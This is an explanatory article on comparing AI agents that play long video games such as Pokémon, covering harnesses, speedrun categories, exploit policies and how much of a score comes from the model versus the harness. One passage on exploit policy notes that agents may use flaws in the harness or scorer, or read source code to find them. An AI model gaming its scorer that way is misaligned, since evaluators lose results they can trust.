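# Comparing AI agents on long video games: harnesses, exploits and the rules of speedrunning

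## Speedruns and game benchmarks for AI agents

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game, or a set part of one, as fast as possible under stated rules. Players have competed at this for decades and have built leaderboards, rulebooks and methods for catching cheats. Since 2025, AI companies, researchers and hobbyists have had AI models play long games from start to finish, mostly to see whether a model can stay on task over thousands of decisions. They soon found, as speedrunners had, that two results are hard to compare unless both runs followed the same rules.

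Two Pokémon runs from 2025 are the standard example. On May 22, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, started Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Pokémon Blue*, a Game Boy role-playing game. The model finished in 406.5 hours, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished the game's sister version, *Pokémon Red*, in 6,470 steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* compares that figure with 18,184 steps for OpenAI's older model o3.

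The Gemini and GPT-5 results were reported in different units, one in hours and the other in steps, and nobody could say which model had done better. A count posted at the time put the Gemini run at 36,801 actions, nearly six times GPT-5's figure, but the two counts are comparable only if an action on one stream covered as much play as a step on the other. The games, the software around the models and the criteria for success all differed between projects, and Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, concluded that meaningful comparison was impossible.

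### Agents, harnesses and steps

An agent is an AI model that acts in an environment over many steps, choosing each action from what it has observed. Most of the agents in these experiments are large language models, which take in text and often images and produce text. Such a model cannot look at a screen or press a button on its own, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold. The harness has to turn the game into input, keep a memory once the history grows too long, offer tools such as a route planner, and carry out the actions. The essay *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes informal tests in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without a refined harness, all struggled to get through the game's first screen, the hero's bedroom. It also warns that with enough scaffolding, the tester is hardly testing the model any more.

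A step is one action decision by the agent. The word is easy to misread. TechRadar, for example, took GPT-5's 6,470 steps to be steps that the game's hero had to make. Karten and colleagues count one action each time the agent sends button presses to the emulator, the program that imitates the original console, so one action can include one or more presses. A frame is a much smaller unit, one update of the game's picture and state, and a Game Boy produces about sixty a second.

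A benchmark tests many models under the same conditions. It needs a scorer, a program that decides whether and how well an agent reached the goal. A benchmark is long-horizon when reaching the goal takes hundreds or thousands of decisions that depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil much of what follows. Karten and colleagues ran such a benchmark as a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Agents only had to beat the first "gym leader" in *Pokémon Emerald*, one of the bosses that mark a player's progress. Even this opening stretch took thousands of steps and millions of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write and that providers charge for.

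### Why researchers use games

Researchers test AI agents on games mostly for practical reasons. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpeedrunBench* that a game is a cheap simulation that anyone can run again, with a clear goal and existing human times to compare a model against. Many games also generate part of their content at random from a number called the seed, so fixing the seed produces the same world each time.

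The models still vary from run to run. Karten and colleagues tested five of them on the opening of *Emerald* with the same harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The fastest model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes for the same section, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

A drawback of famous games is that models have trained on the many online guides to them. One remedy is to use held-out games or levels, which the organisers keep from developers until the test. Fujinuma and colleagues tried a weaker remedy, pairing *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a little-known open-source game of the same kind. They gave ten models an existing run of each game to shorten. The models' ranking on one game did not predict their ranking on the other (the rank correlation was −0.18), which would fit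 with memorised knowledge helping on *Pokémon*. The evidence is thin, though, because no model improved the *Pokémon* run by more than 1%, so that ranking rests on tiny differences. Four of the ten also never produced a *Tuxemon* run that reached the goal.

Most game benchmarks have asked how far an agent gets. That question stops being useful once several agents reach the end, and here speedrunning has something to offer. In the *SpeedrunBench* tests three models reached the first badge of *Pokémon Blue* while playing live from the screen. A pass mark would tie them. By frames they were far apart:

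| Player | Frames to the first badge |
| --- | --- |
| Human record | about 40,435 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 |

The human record is a little over 11 minutes of game time, and the best model's run took about 45. Fujinuma and colleagues say that a speed benchmark is hard to saturate. Any valid run only sets an upper limit on the best possible time, and proving that no faster run is possible would require solving the game completely.

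### Speedrunning and its record keepers

Twin Galaxies, an early keeper of video game records, has published time records since 1982. Players often sent it videos that the public never saw, so rivals could not check a record or learn from it. The shooter *Doom* (1993) changed this by letting players save a replay called a "demo", a small file of recorded inputs that reproduces a run when loaded into the same game. Fans could trade demos over the slow connections of the time, and in November 1994 Simon Widlake opened COMPET-N, a website that ranked players' times on *Doom*'s levels.

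Its successor *Quake* (1996) drew a similar following. Nolan Pflug started a site for *Quake* runs in 1997. It became Speed Demos Archive after a merger the next year and opened to all games in 2004. The archive published only the fastest run of each game, after members who knew the game had examined the recording. Speedrun.com followed in 2014 with looser submission rules and full leaderboards, and by July 2021 it covered more than 20,000 games. Its volunteer moderators, usually players of the game, decide which runs count.

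Speedrunning communities rank runs only within a category, which is a set of rules on the goal, the start and end, the permitted methods and the platform. In the best-known category, any%, players only have to reach the ending, by any route the rules permit. They often use glitches, which are behaviours of the game that its makers did not intend. Glitchless categories ban these, usually according to a list that the community maintains. "Exploit" is a broader term than "glitch" and means the use of any flaw or loophole to gain an advantage. For an AI agent, the flaw may be in the harness or the scorer as well as in the game.

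Speedrunners also distinguish real-time runs from tool-assisted runs, and the two do not compete with each other. In a real-time run, or RTA (for "real-time attack"), a person plays live without pausing or editing the inputs. The maker of a tool-assisted run, or TAS, uses an emulator to advance the game frame by frame and returns to a saved state after each mistake. This produces a list of inputs that may be impossible for a person to perform live. In 2003 a Japanese player known as Morimoto released a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* without making clear what it was. Many viewers thought it was live play and felt cheated when he explained. That December a user called Bisqwit founded the site now called TASVideos, which publishes tool-assisted runs and labels them clearly.

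Agent benchmarks have not always separated tool-assisted runs from real-time ones. Besides live play, *SpeedrunBench* has "offline" settings in which an agent writes out a whole run as a list of inputs, learns how the run went, and revises the list, usually for 200 rounds. This is close to how people make a tool-assisted run, but the human records used for comparison are all real-time. When Fujinuma and colleagues also let agents try up to 200 candidate runs within each round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record on the first level of *SuperTux*, an open-source platform game. That is a good result for a search method, but a speedrunning site would not list it on the same leaderboard as the human time.

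### Where agents stood in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, general-purpose models were finishing games that had seemed far too hard for them a year earlier. In early September, a hobbyist known as CozyBlaze reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed *Portal*, a puzzle game in which the player moves through three-dimensional rooms by opening linked doorways. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the token cost at $571.18 at OpenAI's standard rates, though a $200 subscription covered it. The model made 3,336 tool calls (requests for the harness to do something), about one every 26 seconds.

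The harness froze the game while the model worked out its next move, supplied screenshots and the player's position, then unfroze the game and carried out the inputs. The video, which cuts the pauses, lasts about two hours, so the run took either 24 hours or closer to two, depending on whether the timer stops during pauses. CozyBlaze said that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark.

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), from early December, describes an agent trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. The agent finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a large modern role-playing game, in 23.7 hours, nominally the same time as the *Portal* run. But it played in real time, with no pauses while it computed. It took raw screen images as input, acted through keyboard and mouse, and ran on a single consumer graphics card that it shared with the game. It also finished the game's expansion,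 which its training had not included.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured many runs instead of one. Its benchmark SpireClimb uses *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which the player builds up a deck of cards while fighting through a tower, and the models have to play by clicking on the screen. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, notes that leading models could barely beat the game only months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the October results:

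| Player | Original, base difficulty | Original, hardest difficulty | Sequel, hardest difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | over 90% or not given | 20% | not given |
| Top human players (estimate) | not given | 85% | about 95% |

The source gives no base-difficulty figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, but it reports that the best models win more than 90% of runs at that difficulty. The three-point gap between the two models at the hardest setting is weak evidence of a real difference, since it would take more than a thousand runs of each model to distinguish a gap that small from luck. Epoch AI added the sequel, which came out in 2026, because models know so much about the original. Astra has a higher win rate on the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so this does not show that Astra plays the newer game better. It does suggest that the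 scores on the original do not come from prior knowledge alone.

A specialist program does far better than either model. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous developer 8e9f, describes an engine that learned the game from almost nothing by playing 13.8 million games on a desktop computer over about a month. The engine won 90 of 100 runs at the top difficulty, but it played only one of the game's characters. It used a modification that connects outside programs to the game, and it searched up to 262,000 positions before each move. Its task therefore differed from that of a model that has to find the right card on a screen and click on it.

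Two other first completions came that autumn. On September 21 GPT-6 Astra won *NetHack*, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny had spent months working on his own harnesses, but this time the model wrote the harness and could consult the game's source code (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). In October Google DeepMind reported that four Gemini 4 Argon agents had together killed the Ender Dragon, the final boss of the building game *Minecraft*. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, reports that the agents wrote 2,783 small programs and used about $520 in tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* adds that they played on Easy difficulty and died 605 times.

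### What a fair comparison has to fix

Ranking these runs on one list requires settling five things, starting with the harness and the category. The harness determines what the model sees and can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The category specifies the game, its version, the difficulty, and where a run starts and ends, so *Minecraft* on Easy and *Minecraft* on Hard would be two categories.

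An exploit policy states which flaws in the game, the harness or the scorer a run may use. It also has to cover access to source code, since an agent that can read the code can look for flaws there. The rules have to define the clock, because ranking the same runs by hours, frames, steps, tokens or dollars can produce different orders. Hours can be counted in two ways, since four agents playing for 27 hours have used 108 agent-hours. The rules must also state whether the clock includes time and money spent on failed attempts. Otherwise, a win on the third try looks the same as a win on the first.

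The last part is verification, meaning that someone other than the runner can check what happened. Kenny links to the *NetHack* server's log of the winning game, and the maker of Amber Eye put all 100 sample games online, including the ten losses. For *Portal*, the two-hour video would not be enough for a moderator because it leaves out the pauses, but the full 24 hours of stream recordings might be.

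## What a harness does between the model and the game

A harness repeats a short loop, from the game to the model and back, thousands of times. Builders add to this loop because models lack some of what a player needs. *Research Notes*, an account of running three models on *Pokémon Red* in April 2025, mentions long-term context and executive function. At each stage, though, the harness can do part of the playing as well as pass information between the game and the model.

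Joel Zhang's harness for Gemini is a useful example because he described it for viewers of his stream in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), archived that June. A blogger went to the other extreme in July 2026, writing a harness of about 800 lines meant to give the model as little help as possible. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* prints that harness's instructions in full. The blogger used it to run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*.

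### One decision, from screen to button press

Zhang's program connects to an emulator, takes a screenshot and reads the game's working memory. The memory holds exact values for the hero's position, the state of the team and the layout of the map, which a person would have to judge from the picture. These values help a great deal because models were poor at reading Pokémon's small, pixelated screens. Julian Bradshaw, who compared the Claude and Gemini harnesses in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, thought vision might be the main limit on both models. Zhang also changed the picture with a patch that redraws *Blue* in the style of the next generation of games.

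The harness then lays a grid over the screenshot and adds text about what is on it. Gemini also received a text map that filled in as it explored. Some viewers called the map cheating. Zhang disagreed, arguing that people build mental maps as they play and current models could not. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means that Gemini's progress is little evidence of whether it can keep track of where it has been.

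Sometimes this extra information removes an obstacle the game's designers put there. Rock Tunnel is a dark cave that human players normally light with a move called Flash, but Claude's harness marked the walkable tiles even in the dark. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an account of Claude Opus 4.7's win in May 2026, points out that the model went to get Flash even though it didn't need it.

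Extra information does not always help a model. The harness put a small text label on items and characters, yet Claude Opus 4.5 spent weeks failing to pick up a key card on the floor of an office building. It used just over 50,000 steps in the building, compared with 29,000 for the whole game before that.

Claims that a model plays "by vision alone" need checking against the code. The blogger read nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that some builders who made this claim were pasting coordinates from the game's memory into every turn. In one harness, the screenshot never reached the model. Only one of the nine showed the model only screenshots, and that harness had no way to store memories and stopped after 100 turns.

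Next the harness assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it replies. The context includes the screen, the game data and standing instructions. In both the Claude and Gemini streams, the instructions gave substantial advice on how to approach the game. The blogger's instructions contain no Pokémon advice and tell the model to ignore what it remembers about the games. A harness builder can leave out maps and hints but can't remove what the model learned in training, and Fable 5 used that knowledge despite the instructions. On turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, it wrote that its rival was about to pick Charmander, which the game had not yet shown.

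Gemini could now answer with a button press or hand the problem to one of two specialised agents, each a copy of Gemini with its own instructions. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* takes its choice of when to use them as a sign that it could tell routine situations from complicated ones. One agent planned routes, often by working through breadth-first search in its reasoning, checking every tile one move away, then every tile two moves away, and so on until it reached the goal. The other worked out the order in which to push boulders in Victory Road, the last cave of the game. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) remarks that Gemini needed only these two tools to finish. However, they handled navigation and boulder puzzles, which are where models most often got stuck.

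Every 25 turns, another copy of the model, called Guidance Gemini, criticised the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next. Zhang called its suggestions a "walkthrough", but they came from the model's training data and were often wrong. He had considered supplying a real walkthrough but decided that would be unfair.

After the model replies, the harness extracts the chosen buttons, presses them and waits for the game to update. The builder sets how many presses one reply may contain, and this changes the step count without changing the play. Claude's harness let Opus 4.7 send longer sequences than earlier models could. One commenter thought Opus 4.7 had probably needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, though it took fewer steps. The blogger suggested one to five presses at a time. Fable 5 averaged 3.3, while Claude Opus 4.8 had never used more than three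 in earlier informal runs on the same harness.

Harnesses also handle faulty replies, usually out of sight. When Fable 5 answered without calling a tool, the blogger's program discarded the reply and asked again with the same screenshot. A harness can hold a model back, too. An early version of the program limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which cut the model off mid-reasoning 32 times.

Finally, the harness determines what the model remembers. Keeping the full history causes problems well before the context window is full. Google's researchers found that once the context grew far beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of forming new plans. Zhang's harness therefore replaced the message history with a summary about every 100 actions. The blogger's harness did this every 20 turns and gave the model a page of notes it could freely rewrite.

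How useful notes are depends on the model that writes them. By Anthropic's own account, which the blogger cites, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files after 14,000 steps and was stuck in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had ten well-organised files and three gym badges after the same number of steps. A much smaller model on an early version of the blogger's harness once noted that "all movement directions fail". It continued as if this were true for more than 1,800 turns, until the blogger gave up on the run. The instructions now tell the model to treat its notes as guesses.

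### Three ways out of a cave

An invented cave that fits on one Game Boy screen lets us count what the harness takes over. S is the hero, E is the exit, # is wall and a dot is floor.

```
# # # # # # E #
# . . . # . . #
# . # . # . # #
# . # . . . # #
# S # . . . . #
# # # # # # # #
```

The shortest way out takes 13 moves: up three, right two, down two, right two, up two, right one, up one. This assumes each button press moves the hero one tile and nothing attacks along the way.

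| The harness supplies | The model has to work out | Decisions left to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot only | Where the hero is, what is floor, where the exit is, the route | 13 presses, each in one of four directions |
| Screenshot and a list of walkable tiles | Where the exit is, the route | 13 presses, of which only 3 come at a fork |
| Path-finding tool | Where the exit is | 1 destination |

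A model that sees only the screenshot can mistake a wall for a gap on any press, and it then has to notice that the hero has not moved. The list of tiles prevents this and also shows that ten of the 13 tiles have only one way on without turning back. The other three are forks, all in the open area at the lower right. The model can still go wrong there, but it has far fewer chances to do so than with the screenshot alone.

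A path-finding tool also chooses which way to go at each fork. Many use an algorithm called A* ("A star"), which scores each tile by adding the number of moves taken to reach it to an estimate of the moves still needed. It always explores the tile with the lowest score next. From S the estimate would be nine, since the exit is five columns across and four rows up, but the walls make the true distance 13. As long as the estimate is never too high, the algorithm finds a shortest route. If the harness also labels the exit, the model has almost nothing left to do.

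The same walk can also take a different number of steps. A model that gets only screenshots needs 13 steps if it can press one button per reply, and as few as three if it can press five. A model with the path-finding tool needs one step.

Caves in the game are larger than the screen, and the Claude and Gemini tools handled them differently. Claude's tool could take it to any valid tile it could see, so Claude had to keep choosing intermediate targets to cross a cave several screens long. Gemini's path-finding agent could plan a route halfway across a map if Gemini had already explored the tiles, so on a return trip Gemini could name the exit once.

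Observers disagreed about which tool gave more help. Bradshaw thought Claude's was arguably better, since Gemini mostly navigated on its own. A commenter replied that a maze that took Claude all day would probably take Gemini one or two turns. Neither measured how much the tools helped. Gemini's agent was also a language model that worked through the search without running code, so it could make mistakes that ordinary path-finding code would not.

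### The five parts of a harness

Karten and colleagues describe a game-playing system by five parts, so that people can compare harnesses before they compare models. State is what the system is told about the game. Tools are what it can call on beyond its own reasoning, and memory is what it keeps from earlier turns. Feedback is how it learns whether its actions worked, and fine-tuning is any extra training for the task. This is how they fill in the scheme for the three best-known Pokémon streams, in the versions of about mid-2025:

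| Part | Claude Plays Pokémon | GPT Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | Screen, location, walkable tiles, team statistics | Screen, location, team statistics, money, tile colours | Screen, object positions, tile properties, where the hero can walk |
| Tools | Path-finder, knowledge base | Button presses, a minimap that the model builds itself | Path-finding agent, code execution, tools that the model makes itself |
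| Memory | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Goal tracker, notepad | Notepad, map markers, "mental map" |
| Feedback | Alternates reasoning and acting | Varied | Varied |
| Fine-tuning | None | None | None |

As the last row shows, none of these models was trained specially for the task, so special training cannot explain the streams' different results. The state and tools rows show large differences. GPT had no ready-made path-finder and had to build its own map, so it seems to have had less help with navigation than the other two. That makes its 6,470 steps for *Red* look better, though the table does not include the number of presses allowed in each step.

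The Gemini column also needs a more exact date. Zhang's description from June 2025 lists letting Gemini take notes as a possible future improvement, and mentions neither code execution nor tools that Gemini made for itself. The column therefore probably describes a later version than the one that finished *Blue* in 406.5 hours. For Claude, the blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon* describes the first version, from early 2025, and warns that the tools have changed since.

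The feedback row leaves out that the streams already had some way to check the main model's decisions. Bradshaw's comparison from April 2025 lists a "Critic Claude" and a "Guide Gemini" that reviewed the main model's play. Karten and colleagues, whose competition opened three months later, write that the streams had no explicit mechanism for a model to evaluate its own decisions, and they credit their own project with introducing self-reflection. Their system may well reflect more often or more thoroughly than the streams did.

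The scheme is still useful as a checklist. Its main weakness is that it describes a harness at one moment, and people were rebuilding these harnesses while the models played.

### Help from developers during a run

David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who runs Claude Plays Pokémon, kept his harness fairly simple, writing that he had "explicitly" tried not to "hyper engineer" it. He also wrote that it would be trivial to build a better program for beating the game with Claude in the loop. Bradshaw doubted that it was trivial, though he noted that a small neural network trained on *Red* had beaten the game that February. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey delegated much of the programming to Claude through Anthropic's coding agent, including the overlay that Claude needed to make sense of the screen.

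Zhang thought Claude's framework had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools, so he kept improving the harness during Gemini's first run. On April 14, 2025, when Gemini was stuck in a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout, he added the path-finding agent, and Gemini then solved the maze. He added the boulder agent for the puzzles in Victory Road. He also edited the instructions to discourage planning across several floors at once, after noticing that this led Gemini to hallucinate.

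Zhang said he gave Gemini only one specific hint, that it had to speak to a certain character twice to obtain a key because of a bug that the makers fixed in a later version of the game. Bradshaw reports another hint, also in the Hideout. Zhang told Gemini directly to stay on one floor and solve the maze, but Gemini left the floor anyway.

Zhang chose his improvements after seeing where Gemini failed, which matters more than the occasional hint. A path-finding agent is a general tool, and Gemini could use it for the rest of the game. But because Zhang added it when Gemini was stuck in a maze, it also served as help with that maze. Nobody knows how long Gemini would have taken to get through with the original harness, or whether it would have got through at all.

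For the second run, Zhang promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and restart the run. He launched it on May 17 and restarted it on May 22, with small improvements, so that viewers could watch it alongside a new run by Claude. The restarted run took 406.5 hours. Gemini's first run had taken more than 800, the figure given in PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*.

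The time roughly halved, but the harness may not be the reason. The second run had all the improvements from the start, and it also used a newer version of the model. With only one run of each, luck could also explain part of the gap. Bradshaw noted that the time Claude took to leave the same early cave varied widely depending on how it happened to wander. He thought a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might have taken a year at the speeds of the time.

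Zhang told viewers, "Please don't consider this a benchmark," because Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. When somebody on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." He later raced two Gemini models on stream, which he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*.

### Harnesses after 2025

In early 2026, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* argued that Claude's stream was the best test of progress in the underlying models, because similar projects gave their models much more help. But the gap was already closing, and by about March Gemini had beaten *Blue* without the minimap, the two specialised agents or the data on where it could walk, though it could still write Python scripts to find paths. The account of Claude's win in May describes that harness as comparable to Claude's own.

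Hershey had removed the critic, some hints about how to read the screen and some of the general advice from Claude's harness. For Opus 4.7, he added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and storing screenshots. He probably added the zoom because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had got stuck in Victory Road over switches that they could not see or did not recognise. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming, which suggests that the model had better vision, but nobody had run the older models on the new harness to measure the effect of the other changes.

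Anthropic then announced that Fable 5 had beaten *FireRed* from screenshots alone, but did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the cost. In the blogger's run, Fable 5 won its first gym badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40 and was still early in the game when the run ended at 2,000 turns. This makes Anthropic's claim more believable but doesn't confirm that the model can finish the game from screenshots alone.

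Some newer agents write much of the harness themselves. In the *Minecraft* run of October 2026, each of the four Gemini 4 agents controlled its player through Mineflayer, an open-source library for building *Minecraft* bots. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that the agents planned, wrote and debugged all their programs themselves. The researchers could pause or stop the run but never intervened. A path-finder that an agent writes during the run is part of its performance, unlike Zhang's. Mineflayer is still a lot of human help, since it lets a program act in the game without reading the screen or pressing keys.

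### The Jev run

In September 2026 Christian Mathiesen, a developer at the software company Frigade, used a model called Jev to finish *Pokémon Red*. Jev, which is not a language model, picks from a list of options and assigns odds to them. The run took 37 hours 40 minutes and cost $1.65. Jev made 16,150 decisions, about one every eight seconds, at about a hundredth of a cent each.

The harness did most of what the earlier sections of the loop leave to a language model. It read the state of the game from memory, so Jev did not have to interpret the screen. It found paths with A*, and it followed a route that had been prepared in advance. Mathiesen, in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, is frank about the route: "JEV only knew where to go next because it had a guide." (The line also advertises his company's product, which guides people through software.)

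*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through its dead ends during development, before the final run. This coaching has no obvious place in the five-part scheme. It happened before the run, so it isn't feedback within the run, and it isn't fine-tuning if it changed only the harness. But it may have removed the obstacles on which other models spent weeks.

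Fable 5 cost about 3.7 cents a turn in the blogger's harness, about 360 times as much as one of Jev's decisions. But on each turn Fable 5 had to read a screenshot, work out where it was and what to do next, and choose the buttons, while Jev chose from a list the harness had already drawn up. Jev's run is good evidence that a cheap model can finish *Red* with this much preparation, but weak evidence about what Jev could do without it.

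## How much of a score comes from the harness

Jev and Fable 5 are different models and played in very different harnesses, so their runs can't show how much the model or the harness contributed. To find out, a tester has to run every model in every harness on the same tasks and see whether changing the model or changing the harness affects the scores more. Game benchmarks so far cover only some of these combinations, and the most complete comparisons come from programming tasks.

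### Splitting up a grid of scores

An invented example with two models and two harnesses shows the arithmetic:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Model's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Harness's average | 45 | 65 | 55 |

B wins in harness 1, A wins in harness 2, and on average they tie.

The variance to explain is the spread of the four scores around their overall average of 55. Squaring each score's distance from 55 and adding the results gives 225 + 225 + 25 + 25 = 500. Replacing each score with its model's average gives 55 every time, so the model part is zero. Replacing each score with its harness's average gives values that are all 10 away from 55, so the harness part is 4 × 100 = 400, or 80% of the total.

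The remaining 100, or 20%, is the interaction between model and harness. If their effects simply added up, both models would score 45 in harness 1 and 65 in harness 2. Each actual score differs from that prediction by 5 points, because harness 2 raises A's score by 30 points and B's by only 10.

The choice of model can still matter when the model share is zero. In either harness, the better model scores 10 points more. But which model is better depends on the harness, so a claim that A beats B is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

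The shares also depend on which models and harnesses the tester puts in the grid, and this accounts for much of the disagreement in this field. Suppose the tester adds a much weaker model, C, which scores 10 in harness 1 and 30 in harness 2. The same arithmetic now gives 70% to the model, 26% to the harness and 4% to the interaction, although A, B and the harnesses have not changed.

If each pairing is run only once, the effect of luck can't be separated from the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, therefore repeats every pairing and reports the variation between repeats as a fourth part. That variation can be large. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the noise from a single trial was 0.133, half as much.

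### Games with and without a harness

The best evidence for a long video game is still Karten and colleagues' baseline experiments on the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*. Models called directly, with no modules for perception, memory or planning, made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had already failed, or got stuck in dialogue loops.

Karten and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, general-purpose harnesses that AI companies built for programming. These seemed impressive at first, but over thousands of decisions the agents lost track of what they were doing and misjudged their progress. The same models succeeded in the researchers' own harness, where a central program keeps a plan of the route and calls on separate agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking whether an objective is complete.

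So the harness made the difference between failing and finishing, but the model mattered a lot too. In the researchers' harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much slower than the Gemini models and cost three to four times as much. GPT-5.2 fell in between on both speed and cost. Gemini 3 Pro was slower than Gemini 3 Flash but needed fewer actions.

These experiments don't establish what share of the variance in scores comes from the harness. Including the models run without a harness would distort any such calculation, because they all scored zero and nearly all the variance would be attributed to the harness. Those zeros also come from 2025 models. The following summer, Fable 5 won its first badge in *FireRed* from screenshots alone, in a harness that added little beyond a page of notes.

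*lmgame-Bench* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, because its developers can switch each module of their harness on and off. They tested 13 models on *Super Mario Bros.*, *Tetris*, *Sokoban*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*. Without the harness, 40% of runs failed to beat random play, leaving aside models that can't process images. With it, 86.7% of runs beat random play. Scores rose significantly on every game except *Super Mario Bros.*

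Part of that improvement comes from the model no longer having to interpret the screen itself. On the four grid games, the harness reads the board from the program's internal data and passes it to the model as text. On *Ace Attorney* and *Super Mario Bros.*, it has OpenAI's o3 describe the screen, so a weaker model's score partly reflects how well o3 interprets images. The companion study *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) found that perception helped most in *Sokoban* and *Tetris*, while memory helped most in *2048* and *Candy Crush*.

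The harness also made the models easier to tell apart, since without it many of them scored close to random play. Hu, Huo and colleagues explain in their conference slides on *Lmgame Bench* that the developers keep two leaderboards, one for models without the harness and one for agents with the full harness. This is sensible because a model that reads the board badly but plans well should do poorly on the first and better on the second.

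A more elaborate harness did not help on *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), which tests discovery with 70 short text games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The basic harness adds each new game state to the conversation and accepts one action at a time. With this harness, Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. The agentic condition puts the model in a general agent product, where it can also write code and manage files.

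The researchers ran the agentic condition only on the two hardest of seven tiers. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better there than in the basic harness, even though Kimi had a much larger context window in the agentic one. Opus 5 also did no better in Prime Agent, a product that had scored 95.5% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Those two tiers hold only 20 games and most pairings had a single run, so a modest gain could easily have been missed. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol played only in agentic harnesses, so they have no basic-harness scores for comparison.

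A bigger harness may have had little to fix, since the games contain no pictures and most fit within the model's context window. The hard part is finding the rules. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules in plain language, it won 69 games instead of 18. A Pokémon harness can supply the sight and memory that a model lacks, but a general-purpose harness doesn't include the rules of an unexplained game.

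Even so, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, found a substantial harness effect on 20 text games that also have hidden rules. Here agents play each game five or ten times in a row and can learn from earlier attempts. The researchers compared OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, with the harness that each model's own maker provides. The scores below average the best result from each trial, with every game on a common scale:

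| Model | In OpenCode | In its maker's harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 81.8 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 74.3 (Codex) |

If we treat "the maker's harness" as a single condition, the model accounts for 47% of the variance, the harness for 45% and their interaction for 8%. This is only a rough estimate, because Claude Code and Codex are different programs. Li and colleagues think that models do better in the harnesses they trained with. The effect is large enough to matter for rankings, since Opus 5 in Claude Code slightly outscored its successor, Opus 5.5, in OpenCode (80.1).

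### The argument that the harness matters more

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the harness often determines performance more than the model does. The claim covers only long tasks and leading models of similar ability. The theoretical argument is that a model sees only what the harness puts into its context, and remembers only what the harness carries forward. The paper concludes that staying on course and recovering from errors are therefore properties of the harness.

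This is too strong as a claim about all agents. DiG-bench's basic harness does little more than pass text back and forth, yet Opus 5 worked out the rules of most games in it. A model can notice its own mistake if it can see the evidence. But the argument does explain why a good model can fail when the harness drops that evidence.

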